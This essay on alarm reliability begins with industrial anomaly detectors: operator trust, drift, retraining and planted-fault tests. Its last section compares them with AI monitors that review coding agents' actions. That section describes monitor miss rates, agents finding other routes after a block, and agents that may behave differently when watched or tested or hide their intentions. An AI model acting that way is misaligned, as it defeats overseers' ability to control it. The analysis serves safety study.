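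EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* counts the operator's action in the probability of failure, and the claim must also count the faults the detector misses. If a detector catches 80% of faults and the operator answers 90% of its true alarms, together they deal with 72% of faults. They fail 28% of the time, which gives a risk reduction factor of only 3.6. Even if the detector caught 99% of faults, the factor would be about nine. Using the rates in the log above and the same 80% detector, crew A would provide a factor of 5 and crew B about 1.5. A plant that assumed the typical figure for crew B would greatly overstate its protection.

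### Planting faults when real ones are rare

To verify a claim like this, a plant needs to see how operators respond to true alarms, and most plants have too few. If operators answer all of n true alarms, the plant can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten once 0.9ⁿ falls below 0.05. That takes 29 alarms, or 46 if operators miss one. Showing that they miss fewer than one in 100 takes 299 alarms with no misses. At the equipment failure rate of the offshore wind farm that Vervlimmeren and colleagues studied, collecting 29 true alarms would take about nine years, and collecting 299 would take more than 90.

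Planted faults can help test how operators use the alarm. Atkinson points out that nobody should disturb a hazardous process just to test its alarms, and instead used a simulator during operators' refresher training. For a slow fault, a plant could also feed recorded readings from a failing bearing into the detector and watch how the technician responds to the alarm. Someone has to be ready to step in before the technician stops a healthy turbine, and real alarms must still reach the technician during the test.

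Operators who know that a test is under way will expect a fault, so they will probably watch the screen more closely, answer alarms they would normally ignore and put off other work. An announced exercise therefore shows whether operators can respond correctly, but it probably overstates how often they do so on an ordinary night shift. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that tests will happen during the year without saying when, and to promise that nobody will be disciplined over the results. If operators answer planted alarms much faster than real ones, they have probably learned to recognise the planted ones.

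Even secret tests can change operators' behaviour, because they make the alarm right more often. Only about 1% of alarms from the detector that checks a machine every 30 seconds are true. Planting 29 faults over a year would raise the share of alarms triggered by a real or planted fault to nearly 4%, and planting ten a month would raise it to 11%. Operators who learn from experience may then check more alarms than they would without the tests. That could be a good reason to keep planting faults, but the test results would no longer apply if the plant stopped doing so.

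## Maintaining the alarm when the plant changes

A detector can get worse when the plant changes, even if its software stays the same. This distribution shift can cause a surge of false alarms, which staff notice within a day. It can also make the detector miss faults, which they may not discover for months. Someone therefore has to keep checking the detector for as long as the plant uses it.

### What shifts the readings

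In *Automatic Anomaly Detection in Offshore Wind SCADA Data*, Dienst and Beseler describe a detector at Global Tech I, a German offshore wind farm with 80 turbines. They had only four months of data to train it on. When cold weather came, heaters that had been off during those months switched on, and the detector flagged the extra power use. Staff also changed turbine settings almost daily, and resetting some counters caused a large number of misleading anomalies. Up to 2% of the farm's roughly 25,000 sensors, or about 500, were broken at any time.

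Changes in operation have a similar effect. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) tested many detectors on records of clogging at a French nuclear plant. Many of them shared two false alarms that coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns, and a third that coincided with high river flow and a strong tide. Requiring several detectors to agree would not have removed these alarms, because the readings really were unusual. A power station that starts raising and lowering its output through the day to follow demand may enter states missing from the detector's training data far more often.

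In *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance*, Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas (2021) list recalibrated sensors, replaced components and wear among the causes of drift. They point out that the right response depends on the cause, since wear is something a detector is supposed to find.

| Change | Example | Should the model learn it as normal? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Heaters switch on in the first cold spell | Yes |
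| Operation | Output starts to follow demand | Yes, if this will continue |
| Repair | New fans cool a motor better | Yes, once someone has confirmed that the repair worked |
| Sensor | A replacement reads 3 °C higher | Only if the new sensor is right |
| Ageing | A bearing runs hotter as it wears | No |

### A surge of false alarms or a silent loss of detection

The detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds raises about 86 false alarms a month and catches 90% of faults, which occur once a month. The table shows what happens if either its false-positive rate rises tenfold or its hit rate halves.

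| | Before | False-positive rate up tenfold | Hit rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a month | 86 | 864 | 86 |
| True alarms a month | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Faults missed a year | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.6 |

With the higher false-positive rate, the operator gets 29 false alarms a day instead of three and will complain. The alarms are also no longer worth answering, because even with a $20 check before each $500 inspection, responding would cost about $60,000 a month and save $45,000.

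If the hit rate halves, the operator gets about one alarm fewer every two months. Nobody could see that difference, because the monthly total already varies by about nine up or down by chance. A plant that confirmed the outcome of every alarm might notice two months in a row without a true alarm, which would happen only one time in a hundred at the old hit rate. But it would wait an average of five months for such a gap. Meanwhile the plant loses $22,500 a month to faults that the detector no longer catches.

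Tveten and Stakkeland (2024) produced both results with the same detector in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*. "Concept drift" is a common name for this kind of change. They used data from 45 motors on 15 ships and a model that predicted each motor's winding temperature. On several ships, maintenance work had changed the cooling, so the motors ran cooler than the model predicted. In one example, the prediction error had moved from around zero to around −7 °C.

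The researchers added 1,000 simulated overheating faults to the real data. They then repeated the test with the shifts removed, and again with the shifts reversed so that the motors ran hotter. They also tried a running correction, which subtracts a slowly updated average of past errors from each new error.

| Motors after the shift | Correction | False alarms | Faults missed | Median minutes to detection |
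|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter | None | 189 | 58 | 65 |
| Hotter | Running | 4 | 95 | 72 |
| Unchanged | None | 13 | 66 | 73 |
| Unchanged | Running | 4 | 57 | 73 |
| Cooler | None | 4 | 68 | 82 |
| Cooler | Running | 4 | 30 | 73 |

When the motors ran hotter, false alarms rose from 13 to 189. When they ran cooler, the uncorrected detector raised only four false alarms, so it would have looked better than ever. But it missed more than twice as many faults as the corrected one and took nine minutes longer to find a typical fault, an effect Tveten and Stakkeland call "blinding".

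The delay was only nine minutes because these faults developed very quickly. The simulated temperature rose by 0.62 °C a minute, so a fault needs about 11 minutes to make up a 7 °C offset. If the gearbox bearing in turbine 14 were wearing out and warming by 0.1 °C a day, its prediction error would normally pass 4 °C after 40 days. If a new oil cooler had lowered the healthy temperature by 7 °C, the error would take 110 days to reach 4 °C, and the gearbox might fail before then.

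Tveten and Stakkeland's detector, like many others, responds only to temperatures above the prediction. A plant could easily add a message to the engineer, not the operator, when a machine runs cooler than predicted for several days. The engineer would then learn of a change that could keep the detector from noticing overheating, before a missed fault revealed it.

### Cold-weather alarms at Duke Energy

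Augspurger told EPRI Journal in 2018 that the polar vortex, a mass of Arctic air that had moved south a few years earlier, set off "a storm of unexpected alarms" at Duke Energy's monitoring centres. The staff had to retrain the software to treat such low equipment temperatures as acceptable.

Augspurger didn't say how many alarms there were or how long the retraining took. The cause of the alarms was probably easy to recognise, because cold weather affects many machines at once. When a single motor runs 7 °C cooler after a repair, the analyst has no similar change in other machines to help identify the cause.

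Retraining on data from a cold spell also carries some risk. Extreme cold causes real faults, such as frozen pipes, and analysts have little time to find them during an alarm storm. If they include every machine's readings from that week, the model may learn some of those faults as normal winter behaviour. It would be safer to leave out the readings from any machine that needed a repair soon afterwards.

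### EDF's TAMIS and unfamiliar data

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the French utility EDF and the computer science institute Inria, describes a detector in daily use called TAMIS. It checks forecasts of the next day's electricity production and doesn't monitor equipment. EDF uses the forecasts to balance supply with demand and to trade electricity, and it has far too many for experts to read.

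Each forecast has 48 half-hourly values. TAMIS reduces them to 20 features, such as the highest value, the number of missing values and the jump from the end of the previous day. It then uses two methods to compare the features with three years of history. One estimates how rare each feature's value is, and the other, called ASHES, measures how far the value lies beyond past extremes. A model trained on days that experts have labelled combines the two results into one score.

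Experts receive a short daily report of the highest-ranked anomalies. Before TAMIS, their main problem was the volume of alarms, and they said the ranked list made it easier to decide what to look at first. Vautier and colleagues don't give the number of alarms before and after, so the size of the improvement isn't clear. They report that most false positives came from data unlike the training data.

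They tested this weakness by training TAMIS on a mixture of thermal and hydraulic data, then applying it to separate thermal and hydraulic datasets. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of flagged days that are truly abnormal as the threshold moves from strict to loose. On the thermal data, accuracy fell by about 34% for TAMIS and 53% for ASHES alone, so combining methods seems to have made the system less sensitive to unfamiliar data.

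However, the thermal dataset has only 12 anomalies among 578 labelled days, so a few of them could change the result considerably. The measure also falls when anomalies are rarer. Random scores would average about 5% on the mixed data and 2% on the thermal data. The 34% may therefore partly reflect a lower base rate and harder cases. As in Blakely's comparison of a simulator and a real test loop, accuracy on one set of data did not reliably predict accuracy on another.

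When EDF adds a new production unit, it starts with a general model and retrains it as experts accept or reject the alarms in the daily report. This collects labels efficiently, but it works better for false alarms than for misses. If an abnormal forecast never ranks high enough to reach the report, nobody labels it, and retraining can't correct the miss.

### Deciding when to retrain

A drift test watches for a lasting change in the detector's prediction errors. Tveten and Stakkeland used one based on

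drift score = average error since a given date × √(number of readings since then)

The test used the absolute value of the result, so it could find shifts in either direction. An average error of 2 °C over 25 readings gives a score of 10, and so does 1 °C over 100 readings. A small shift can therefore trigger the test if it lasts long enough.

Drift tests also raise false alarms. Martinez and colleagues asked four experts to mark changes in three years of data from 98 wind turbines, then compared their marks with the output of ten standard tests. When the most precise test flagged a change, it was right 57% of the time, but it found only 32% of the changes. Two tests found 82%, and the more precise of these was right 41% of the time. The researchers used settings from an earlier article, so tuning might improve the results. They also treated the experts' marks as correct, although the experts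 made them by looking at graphs.

Those error rates matter because a large operator has many models to maintain. Martinez and colleagues estimate ten models per turbine, or 10,000 for a fleet of 1,000 turbines. If each model's data shifted once a year, the better of the two sensitive tests would produce about 55 drift warnings a day, most of them false.

The alternative is to retrain on a schedule. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a study of software that estimates hard-to-measure process values, suggests daily or weekly retraining for slow drift, and otherwise retraining when errors stay high for several periods in a row. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found that, for forecasting computer capacity, retraining after a drift test was usually about as accurate as retraining every month. In some cases it was clearly worse, apparently because the model retrained before it had enough data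 from after the change.

A monthly retraining schedule can have the same problem. Tveten and Stakkeland warn that results are unpredictable when the training data contains readings from both before and after a shift. If a machine was repaired ten days ago, a model trained on the last 30 days learns a mixture of its behavior before and after the repair, which doesn't match how it runs now.

Maintenance records would often be a better trigger for retraining than a monthly schedule or a drift test. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends planning the retraining when engineers know that the process will change. A work order for new cooling fans gives the date of the change and its likely direction, which a monthly schedule can't. Drift tests are still useful for changes that nobody recorded. On the ships, the researchers found the shift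 in the data and only later learned that maintenance had caused it.

Whoever notices the problem also has to reach someone who can fix it. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), which concerns visual inspection in factories, points out that quality engineers see a model's errors every day but machine learning engineers do the retraining. Monitoring centres have a similar division of labour. The paper says a correction can take weeks to months in regulated manufacturing, though it doesn't measure this delay. A control room operator who gets 29 false alarms a day will find a way to silence them long before a correction that slow arrives.

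### Learning a slow fault as normal

Frequent retraining can make a detector adapt to the fault it should detect. Suppose turbine 14's bearing is wearing out and warming by 0.1 °C a day, and each day software adds the model's average error over the last 30 days to the expected bearing temperature. That average lags the current error by about 15 days, so the corrected error never exceeds about 1.5 °C. After 120 days the bearing is 12 °C too hot, and no alarm has sounded.

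For this reason, Martinez and colleagues reject continuous adaptation for fault detection. Tveten and Stakkeland keep it but add a delay, so that the correction ignores the most recent readings. The overheating faults they study last a few hours, and they count a change as drift only if it lasts more than a day, so the delay can be longer than any fault. This approach would not suit a gearbox bearing, which may take months to fail, because a six-month delay would leave the detector prone to false alarms or missed faults for six months after every repair.

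How long a change lasts doesn't show whether it is a slow fault or a harmless shift, so someone has to investigate the cause. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that adapts when the readings change and shows the operator which signals now influence its predictions. The paper's example is a simulated steel mill, where a new product can change the readings much as a failing bearing does. When a bearing began to fail, the influence of one motor's current changed direction. An expert who knows that this current matters for bearings would then check the raw readings and recent repairs before deciding whether to stop the mill.

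A limit on the total correction would be simpler, and Tveten and Stakkeland mention it as an easy extension of their method. For turbine 14, the software could correct errors of up to 3 °C on its own and require an inspection before going further. At 0.1 °C a day, the worn bearing would reach that limit in about six weeks. The plant should also keep the original model running in the background, because its error would show the full 12 °C.

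### Retraining when nobody answered the alarms

Retraining needs healthy data, and ignored alarms make healthy data harder to identify. In the invented log of 200 alarms, crew B ignored six of its ten true alarms. If an engineer assumed that every ignored alarm was false and added those readings to the training data, the detector would learn to classify six real faults as normal. It would then raise fewer alarms for similar faults, so the crew's neglect would seem justified.

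Labels may also come too late to help. *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams* (2025) suggests that where data changes quickly and labels arrive slowly, it may be better to assume that none will come. This assumption is reasonable for designing the detector, but without labels nobody can tell whether the detector still works.

Some labels don't depend on anyone answering an alarm. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends taking them from automatic trip logs and maintenance archives, which plants already keep. An engineer can use these records to exclude the months before each recorded failure from the training data, as Vervlimmeren and colleagues did with their wind farms. This removes the worst faults, but not those still developing or those a technician fixed without recording them. Inspecting a sample of ignored alarms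 would find some of these.

Planned changes need a label too. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) describes a detector in a working telephone network where, after planned changes, engineers had to tell the developers that a persistent anomaly was now normal. Plant staff could add this label when they close the work order, while the person who did the work still remembers what changed.

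### Checking that a quieter detector still finds faults

Raising the threshold is the quickest remedy for a surge in false alarms, but it can go wrong, as Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) show in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*. They trained a cyberattack detector on 2015 data from a small working water treatment plant built for security research, and set its threshold to allow about one false alarm every three hours. On data from 2017, it raised three or four false alarms an hour, roughly the same tenfold increase as in the earlier example.

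The researchers tried resetting the threshold using the 2017 data and, separately, training a new model on it. Both changes brought false alarms back under control on data from 2019, but neither version still detected attacks effectively. In 2015 the original had caught 20 of 41 attacks. Another version, which monitored network traffic, found only two of six attacks in the later data after the same changes.

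The 2019 data contains few attacks, so the loss is hard to measure precisely. The plant's configuration may also have changed between 2015 and 2019, in which case new data from 2019 might have helped. Still, an operator would have seen only that the false alarms had stopped, and would probably have thought the repair had worked.

An engineer therefore has to test both the false alarm rate and the hit rate after every adjustment. Running the alarm for one day without alerting operators is enough to distinguish three false alarms a day from 29. Testing the hit rate requires simulated faults, since recordings of old ones may no longer match the plant. The engineer can add a gradual 12 °C rise to recent healthy readings and see when the alarm sounds, much as Tveten and Stakkeland added simulated faults to their readings.

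### Suspending the alarm

*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* recommends suspending a detector's decisions after a change until it has retrained on the new conditions. This spares operators a run of false alarms but leaves the machine less protected just after a repair, when a mistake by the repair crew may show up.

The suspension can also last much longer than intended. Vervlimmeren and colleagues trained and tuned their model on 5,500 hours of healthy operation per turbine. A plant that waited for that much new data would have no detector for more than seven months. A correction to the prediction error, like the one used on the ships, needs far less data and could keep the detector running for most of that time, provided the shift is a simple step up or down.

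Fixed limit alarms should stay on throughout. In the test on ship motors, a fixed limit of 130 °C caught all 1,000 faults in every condition, with at most one false alarm, but it typically gave only 15 minutes' warning before failure, compared with about 50 for the detector. According to the study, setting the limit that low required a long record of how the motors normally run.

A plant can send the detector's alarms to an engineer for a few weeks instead of switching the detector off. The engineer can collect labels, watch for real faults and decide when the detector is ready for operators again. As with any suppressed alarm, the control room should show that the detector's alarm is suspended and until when.

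### How fast trust falls and recovers

The best evidence on how people adjust when an automatic aid's reliability changes comes from students classifying ships on a screen. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments with 240 students. The aid's accuracy changed without warning, in one case from 90% to 30% and back. After each decision, students saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards its true accuracy but lagged behind and never quite reached it.

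The model that fitted best combines a slow estimate with a fast one. Each changes after every result by

change = learning rate × (result − current estimate)

where the result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. People normally use the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two are far apart. With average values from one group, a person who rates an aid at 90% would drop to 87% after one error and 38% after two in a row. One correct result would then bring the rating back to 85%.

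Brief runs of errors can therefore cause a sharp loss of confidence that soon passes. People take longer to adjust to a lasting change. The slow learning rate averaged 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the group, so people need 17 to 69 results to close half the gap between their estimate and the truth. The students got a result every time, but a technician who learns the outcome of one alarm a week would need four to 16 months to do the same. Some people may not adjust at all. Among students whose results clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the group.

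These were estimates of accuracy, and trust may behave differently. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people judge colours with an aid whose accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Ratings of trust didn't change detectably in either group, but people followed the aid's advice slightly more as it improved and slightly less as it got worse. In a later experiment with feedback on performance, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the aid's initial accuracy affected trust, but trust again didn't change with the aid's later accuracy. Schuler also found that behaviour could change while average trust stayed the same.

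Plants can't reliably predict from these findings how long trust will take to recover. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, observes that the usual theory predicts that trust will fall after a failure and then recover, but not how long either will take. The participants in the ship and colour experiments were students or online volunteers who made hundreds of decisions in one sitting. Plant staff who had 864 false alarms in a month may well take longer to regain trust, since many will have stopped checking the alarms and won't notice that they have improved.

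The students in Strickland and colleagues' study had no warning of the changes, so telling staff about a change might help them adjust faster. A useful notice would be specific: "The oil cooler on turbine 14 was replaced on 3 March. We retrained the bearing alarm on 20 March. It should now sound about three times a week, down from 20." Schuler's students complied with alarms about equally often with or without reliability figures, so a notice alone probably won't get everyone to respond to the alarm again. The engineer could also tell the crew the outcome of each alarm for the first few weeks, including those they ignored.

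## What plant experience predicts about people overseeing more capable AI monitors

An AI monitor watches a process or another AI system and flags cases for a person to review. Many of the newest monitors watch AI agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer to do jobs such as programming. Others sort security alerts or look for failing bearings. If people treat these monitors as plant staff treat anomaly detectors, four predictions follow. Evidence from monitors already in use could disprove any of them.

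| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| When harmful actions are rare, most flags are false even if the monitor is strong | A monitor whose flags on ordinary activity are mostly true, although harm is rare |
| As monitors improve, the main danger moves from ignored flags to unquestioned silence | With a better monitor, most of the harm that gets through still passes a person who saw a flag |
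| People neglect flags more when they can't cross-check them | Reviewers who can check do no better than those who can't |
| A first layer of triage makes flags credible again but hides its own misses | Triage that loses no true flags, or that leaves people as sceptical as before |

Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell both the agents and the monitors.

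### Flags when harmful actions are rare

Suppose AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag nearly all ten, along with about 1,000 harmless actions. Only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Reviewing all 1,010 flags at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a day's work for ten or eleven people.

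Analysts in security operations centres, who review alerts about possible cyberattacks, already face worse odds that an alert is real. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of a day's alerts related to a true attack. At five minutes an alert, analysts there would work more than 800 hours for each true one. According to the survey, analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools supply. In interviews, analysts also said that long runs of false alerts made their decisions worse, but nobody measured this effect. The 0.01% figure comes from a single centre and can't include attacks that nobody recognised.

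Flags are right much more often when the problem is common. OpenAI has a monitor that reads proposed changes to software and comments on suspected bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the monitor commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of those comments, 46% were followed by edits to the code, compared with 53% of the comments on changes written by people. An edit doesn't prove that the comment was right, but these rates are far above 1%. Bugs are common in new code, and the designers also designed the monitor to withhold doubtful ones.

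Monitors that check an agent's commands are closer to the million-action example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reviews commands from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a million actions would produce 4,000 false flags, but many of these would never reach a person. The software sends the agent the reason for the block, and the agent usually finds another way. If it doesn't, it can prompt the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and leaves the decision to the user.

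The arithmetic of rare events therefore holds for these monitors, but people don't necessarily have to do the 84 hours of review, because a machine usually responds to a false block by retrying once. This doesn't work for plant detectors, because the equipment they monitor, such as a bearing, can't try a safer action after an alarm.

### From ignored flags to unquestioned silence

Before it had this monitor, Claude Code asked its user to approve commands one at a time. These prompts worked like alarms from a very poor detector, since they appeared for harmless commands as well as dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of prompts. About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the software not to ask again, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with no prompts.

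A 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands really are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with planted faults. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and during each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.) The company then showed the same commands to the monitor. Its figures give these four outcomes:

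| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Monitor allowed** | 6 | 110 |

With prompts alone, people would have looked at and approved 910 dangerous commands. With the monitor, 116 would have got through without anyone seeing them. That is about seven-eighths fewer, and the remaining failures came from missing warnings instead of ignored ones. This is the best evidence for the prediction, although users can still tell the agent to go ahead after a block, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they do so.

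The testers would have added little protection beyond the monitor. They refused 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it wrongly allowed. If a tester had also read every command, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. That looks like the cry-wolf effect, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. People guarding their own files would probably refuse the command more than 13.6% of the time, but they would have to do much better than that to match the monitor.

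Checking the actions a good monitor leaves unflagged is harder than checking the ones it flags. In the million-action example, the monitor misses one harmful action every ten days. If the reviewers spent their 84 hours a day reading 1,010 randomly chosen unflagged actions, they would find a missed one about once in 27 years. A plant can learn a lot by inspecting a sample of ignored alarms, but the reviewers would learn almost nothing from sampling so many unflagged actions with so few harmful ones among them. Planted cases are the practical alternative, and software has a great advantage here. Anthropic planted more than 1,000 in one study, while the wind farm discussed earlier would need over 90 years to collect 299 true alarms.

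A few successful tests aren't enough, though. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all four variants right four times in a row averaged only 86%. If errors had occurred at random at a rate of 3%, that chance would have been about 61%, so the models' errors were concentrated on particular questions.

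A monitor with a 99% hit rate might likewise miss one kind of harmful action nearly every time and catch all the others. Someone who tried it on a few examples could easily conclude that an action was safe whenever the monitor raised no alarm. The comparison is loose, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, which matters little to a monitor that reads commands. Individual volunteers got only about 91% of the original questions right.

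Some users do check on an agent that reports no problems. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study in which experienced users let the agent work unattended for longer but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual, as a good control room operator would. This doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, and the problems a monitor misses may not seem unusual. Trębacz and colleagues, who designed OpenAI's code monitor, call over-reliance "a serious risk" because a team could take a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. They report fewer later bug fixes since they introduced the monitor, but give no figures.

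### Flags that reviewers can't check

Students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments rarely ignored an alarm if they could check it. The evidence that people treat AI monitors the same way is mostly indirect. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) summarises interviews and surveys in which security analysts complained of too many alerts, uneven quality and too little context to judge them. We can't tell from their complaints whether the number of alerts or the lack of context made them neglect alerts, because they faced both at once.

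According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans the agent writes before starting a job. One possible reason is that users can compare a plan with what they wanted but may not understand a long command. The gap could also arise because plans come up less often, or because users reject some plans as a matter of taste.

The planted commands don't fit this prediction well. The testers could read each one, and it was clearly dangerous, yet 86% approved it. Being able to check evidently isn't enough when reviewers must read the fiftieth prompt as carefully as the first. Manzey and colleagues saw something similar when they gave students extra work. The prediction probably holds only for reviewers who have time to check.

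Showing reviewers a confidence score may not help either. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, in which case an analyst should investigate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being real. They then simulated an analyst who investigates only when the displayed score reaches 70%, and the number of missed attacks rose considerably. The researchers chose the 70% themselves and no analysts took part, so the simulation shows how such a habit would affect missed attacks but not how many analysts have it.

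In a simple, direct test, a company could give half its reviewers the evidence behind each flag and the other half only the flag, then plant some true cases and count how many each half caught.

### Triage by a second AI

Anthropic built its monitor in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons about the case before deciding whether to block it. The table applies each stage's published error rates to the million actions, ten of which are harmful.

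| | False flags a day | True flags a day | Share true | Harmful actions missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 85,000 | 9.3 | 0.01% | 0.7 |
| Filter, then second look | 4,000 | 8.3 | 0.2% | 1.7 |

The second look removes 95% of the false flags and makes the remaining flags about 19 times as likely to be true, but it also more than doubles the misses. Duke Energy's analysts make a similar tradeoff when they dismiss 99 of every 100 alarms, though they leave a record of cases that someone can compare with later failures.

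In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The 17% miss rate rests on only 52 real cases, so the true figure could be from about 8% to 30%. The 17% may also be too low because the 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, which leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. OpenAI's tests of its code monitor have the same gap, since they use bugs that people had already found.

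It is less clear whether triage restores credibility. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that approves or denies any action Codex tries to take outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 required going outside the sandbox and would previously have interrupted the user. The monitor approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

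Users should pay far more attention to three questions than to 720. Neither company has published figures on whether they do, such as how often users refuse the few requests that still reach them. The closest evidence comes from the code monitor. Its designers deliberately let it miss some bugs so that developers would trust its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to those comments were positive. But without figures for a noisier version, nobody can tell how much of that approval resulted from the designers' choice. Duke's experience is still better evidence that triage restores credibility.

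### A language-model agent on a paper machine

One experiment brought a language model into plant monitoring itself. Löwenmark and colleagues worked with vibration data from a Swedish paper machine, and Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, say that analysts find fewer than 20% of existing alarms informative. Faulty cables and sensors cause many of the others. Their agent judges a component in four steps:

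1. It takes the day's recordings from the component's sensors.
2. Software finds the five most similar recordings from other components for each one.
3. The agent reads what analysts wrote about those components at the time, such as a note ordering a new bearing, and how many days before or after the note each recording was made.
4. It raises an alarm or asks for the next day's data.

The researchers tested this on 130 cases where an analyst had eventually written a note, starting 50 days before the note. The agent's diagnosis was at least partly right in 71% of them, compared with 36% for a simple keyword rule that used the same recordings. The agent raised an alarm on its own in 77 cases and was right in about three-quarters of those, so about 45% of all cases ended in a correct alarm. Some of the remaining cases were not misses. A second language model graded the answers, and a human analyst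 who checked the first ten found that two of the supposed errors were routine maintenance with no fault to find.

Löwenmark and colleagues also tested the agent for false alarms by giving it data from 20 cases just after a part had been replaced, when the machine should mostly have been healthy. It raised one false alarm, but each test covered only 16 to 18 days. At the same rate, the machine's 126 components would produce a false alarm about every three days, or 135 a year. If each component developed a fault once every two years and the agent caught 45% of them, it would raise 28 true alarms a year. Only 17% of its alarms would then be true, which is no improvement on the existing system.

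The estimate is very rough, because the fault rate is invented and a single false alarm in 20 tests is compatible with a rate five times higher or 40 times lower. It does show why one false alarm in 20 tests isn't enough evidence to tell whether the agent would avoid the problem of rare faults. The human analyst thought the agent would add value to existing systems, particularly when it gave reasons based on the trend at each sensor. Nobody has yet tested whether analysts who use the agent respond better to alarms.

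### Where the comparison with plants fails

An AI agent may behave differently if it can tell that a monitor is present or that a case is a test, whereas a bearing wears the same way whether or not it is monitored. A hit rate measured on planted cases might therefore be too high for real ones, and it could change with each new version of the agent even if the monitor stayed the same. Trębacz and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't protect against a model that is hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a request that looks harmless. Plant experience offers little guidance on this. The nearest equivalent is an operator who answers alarms more promptly during an announced exercise, but there the operator's behavior changes, not that of the equipment being monitored.

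A language model can also write a persuasive explanation for a wrong judgment, whereas an anomaly detector that is wrong about turbine 14 can't explain why the bearing must be failing, or why it isn't. Anthropic removes an agent's own explanations before its monitor judges an action, so that they don't sway the monitor toward approval. Leaving in the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the monitor worse at catching harmful actions. Human reviewers usually have no such protection from the monitor's explanations. A reviewer who reads only those explanations hasn't cross-checked the flag, because a false flag may come with reasons as convincing as a true one's. People might therefore comply with false flags more than plant experience suggests.

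The reviewer may also be less able than the monitor to judge a command. A technician who doubts a bearing alarm can open the gearbox, but a person asked to approve a command may not understand what it does. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise among the reasons users approve commands they shouldn't. Operators learn an alarm's predictive value by finding out whether it was right. If reviewers can't find out even afterwards, they can't learn how reliable the monitor is, and their trust may depend more on its reputation than on its record. A missed bearing fault also ends in a breakdown that everyone notices, but a data leak the monitor misses may never be discovered.

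People sometimes have information that the AI lacks. The analyst on the paper machine project knew which work was scheduled maintenance, but the language model that marked the answers lacked this information.

### The case that better monitors solve the problem

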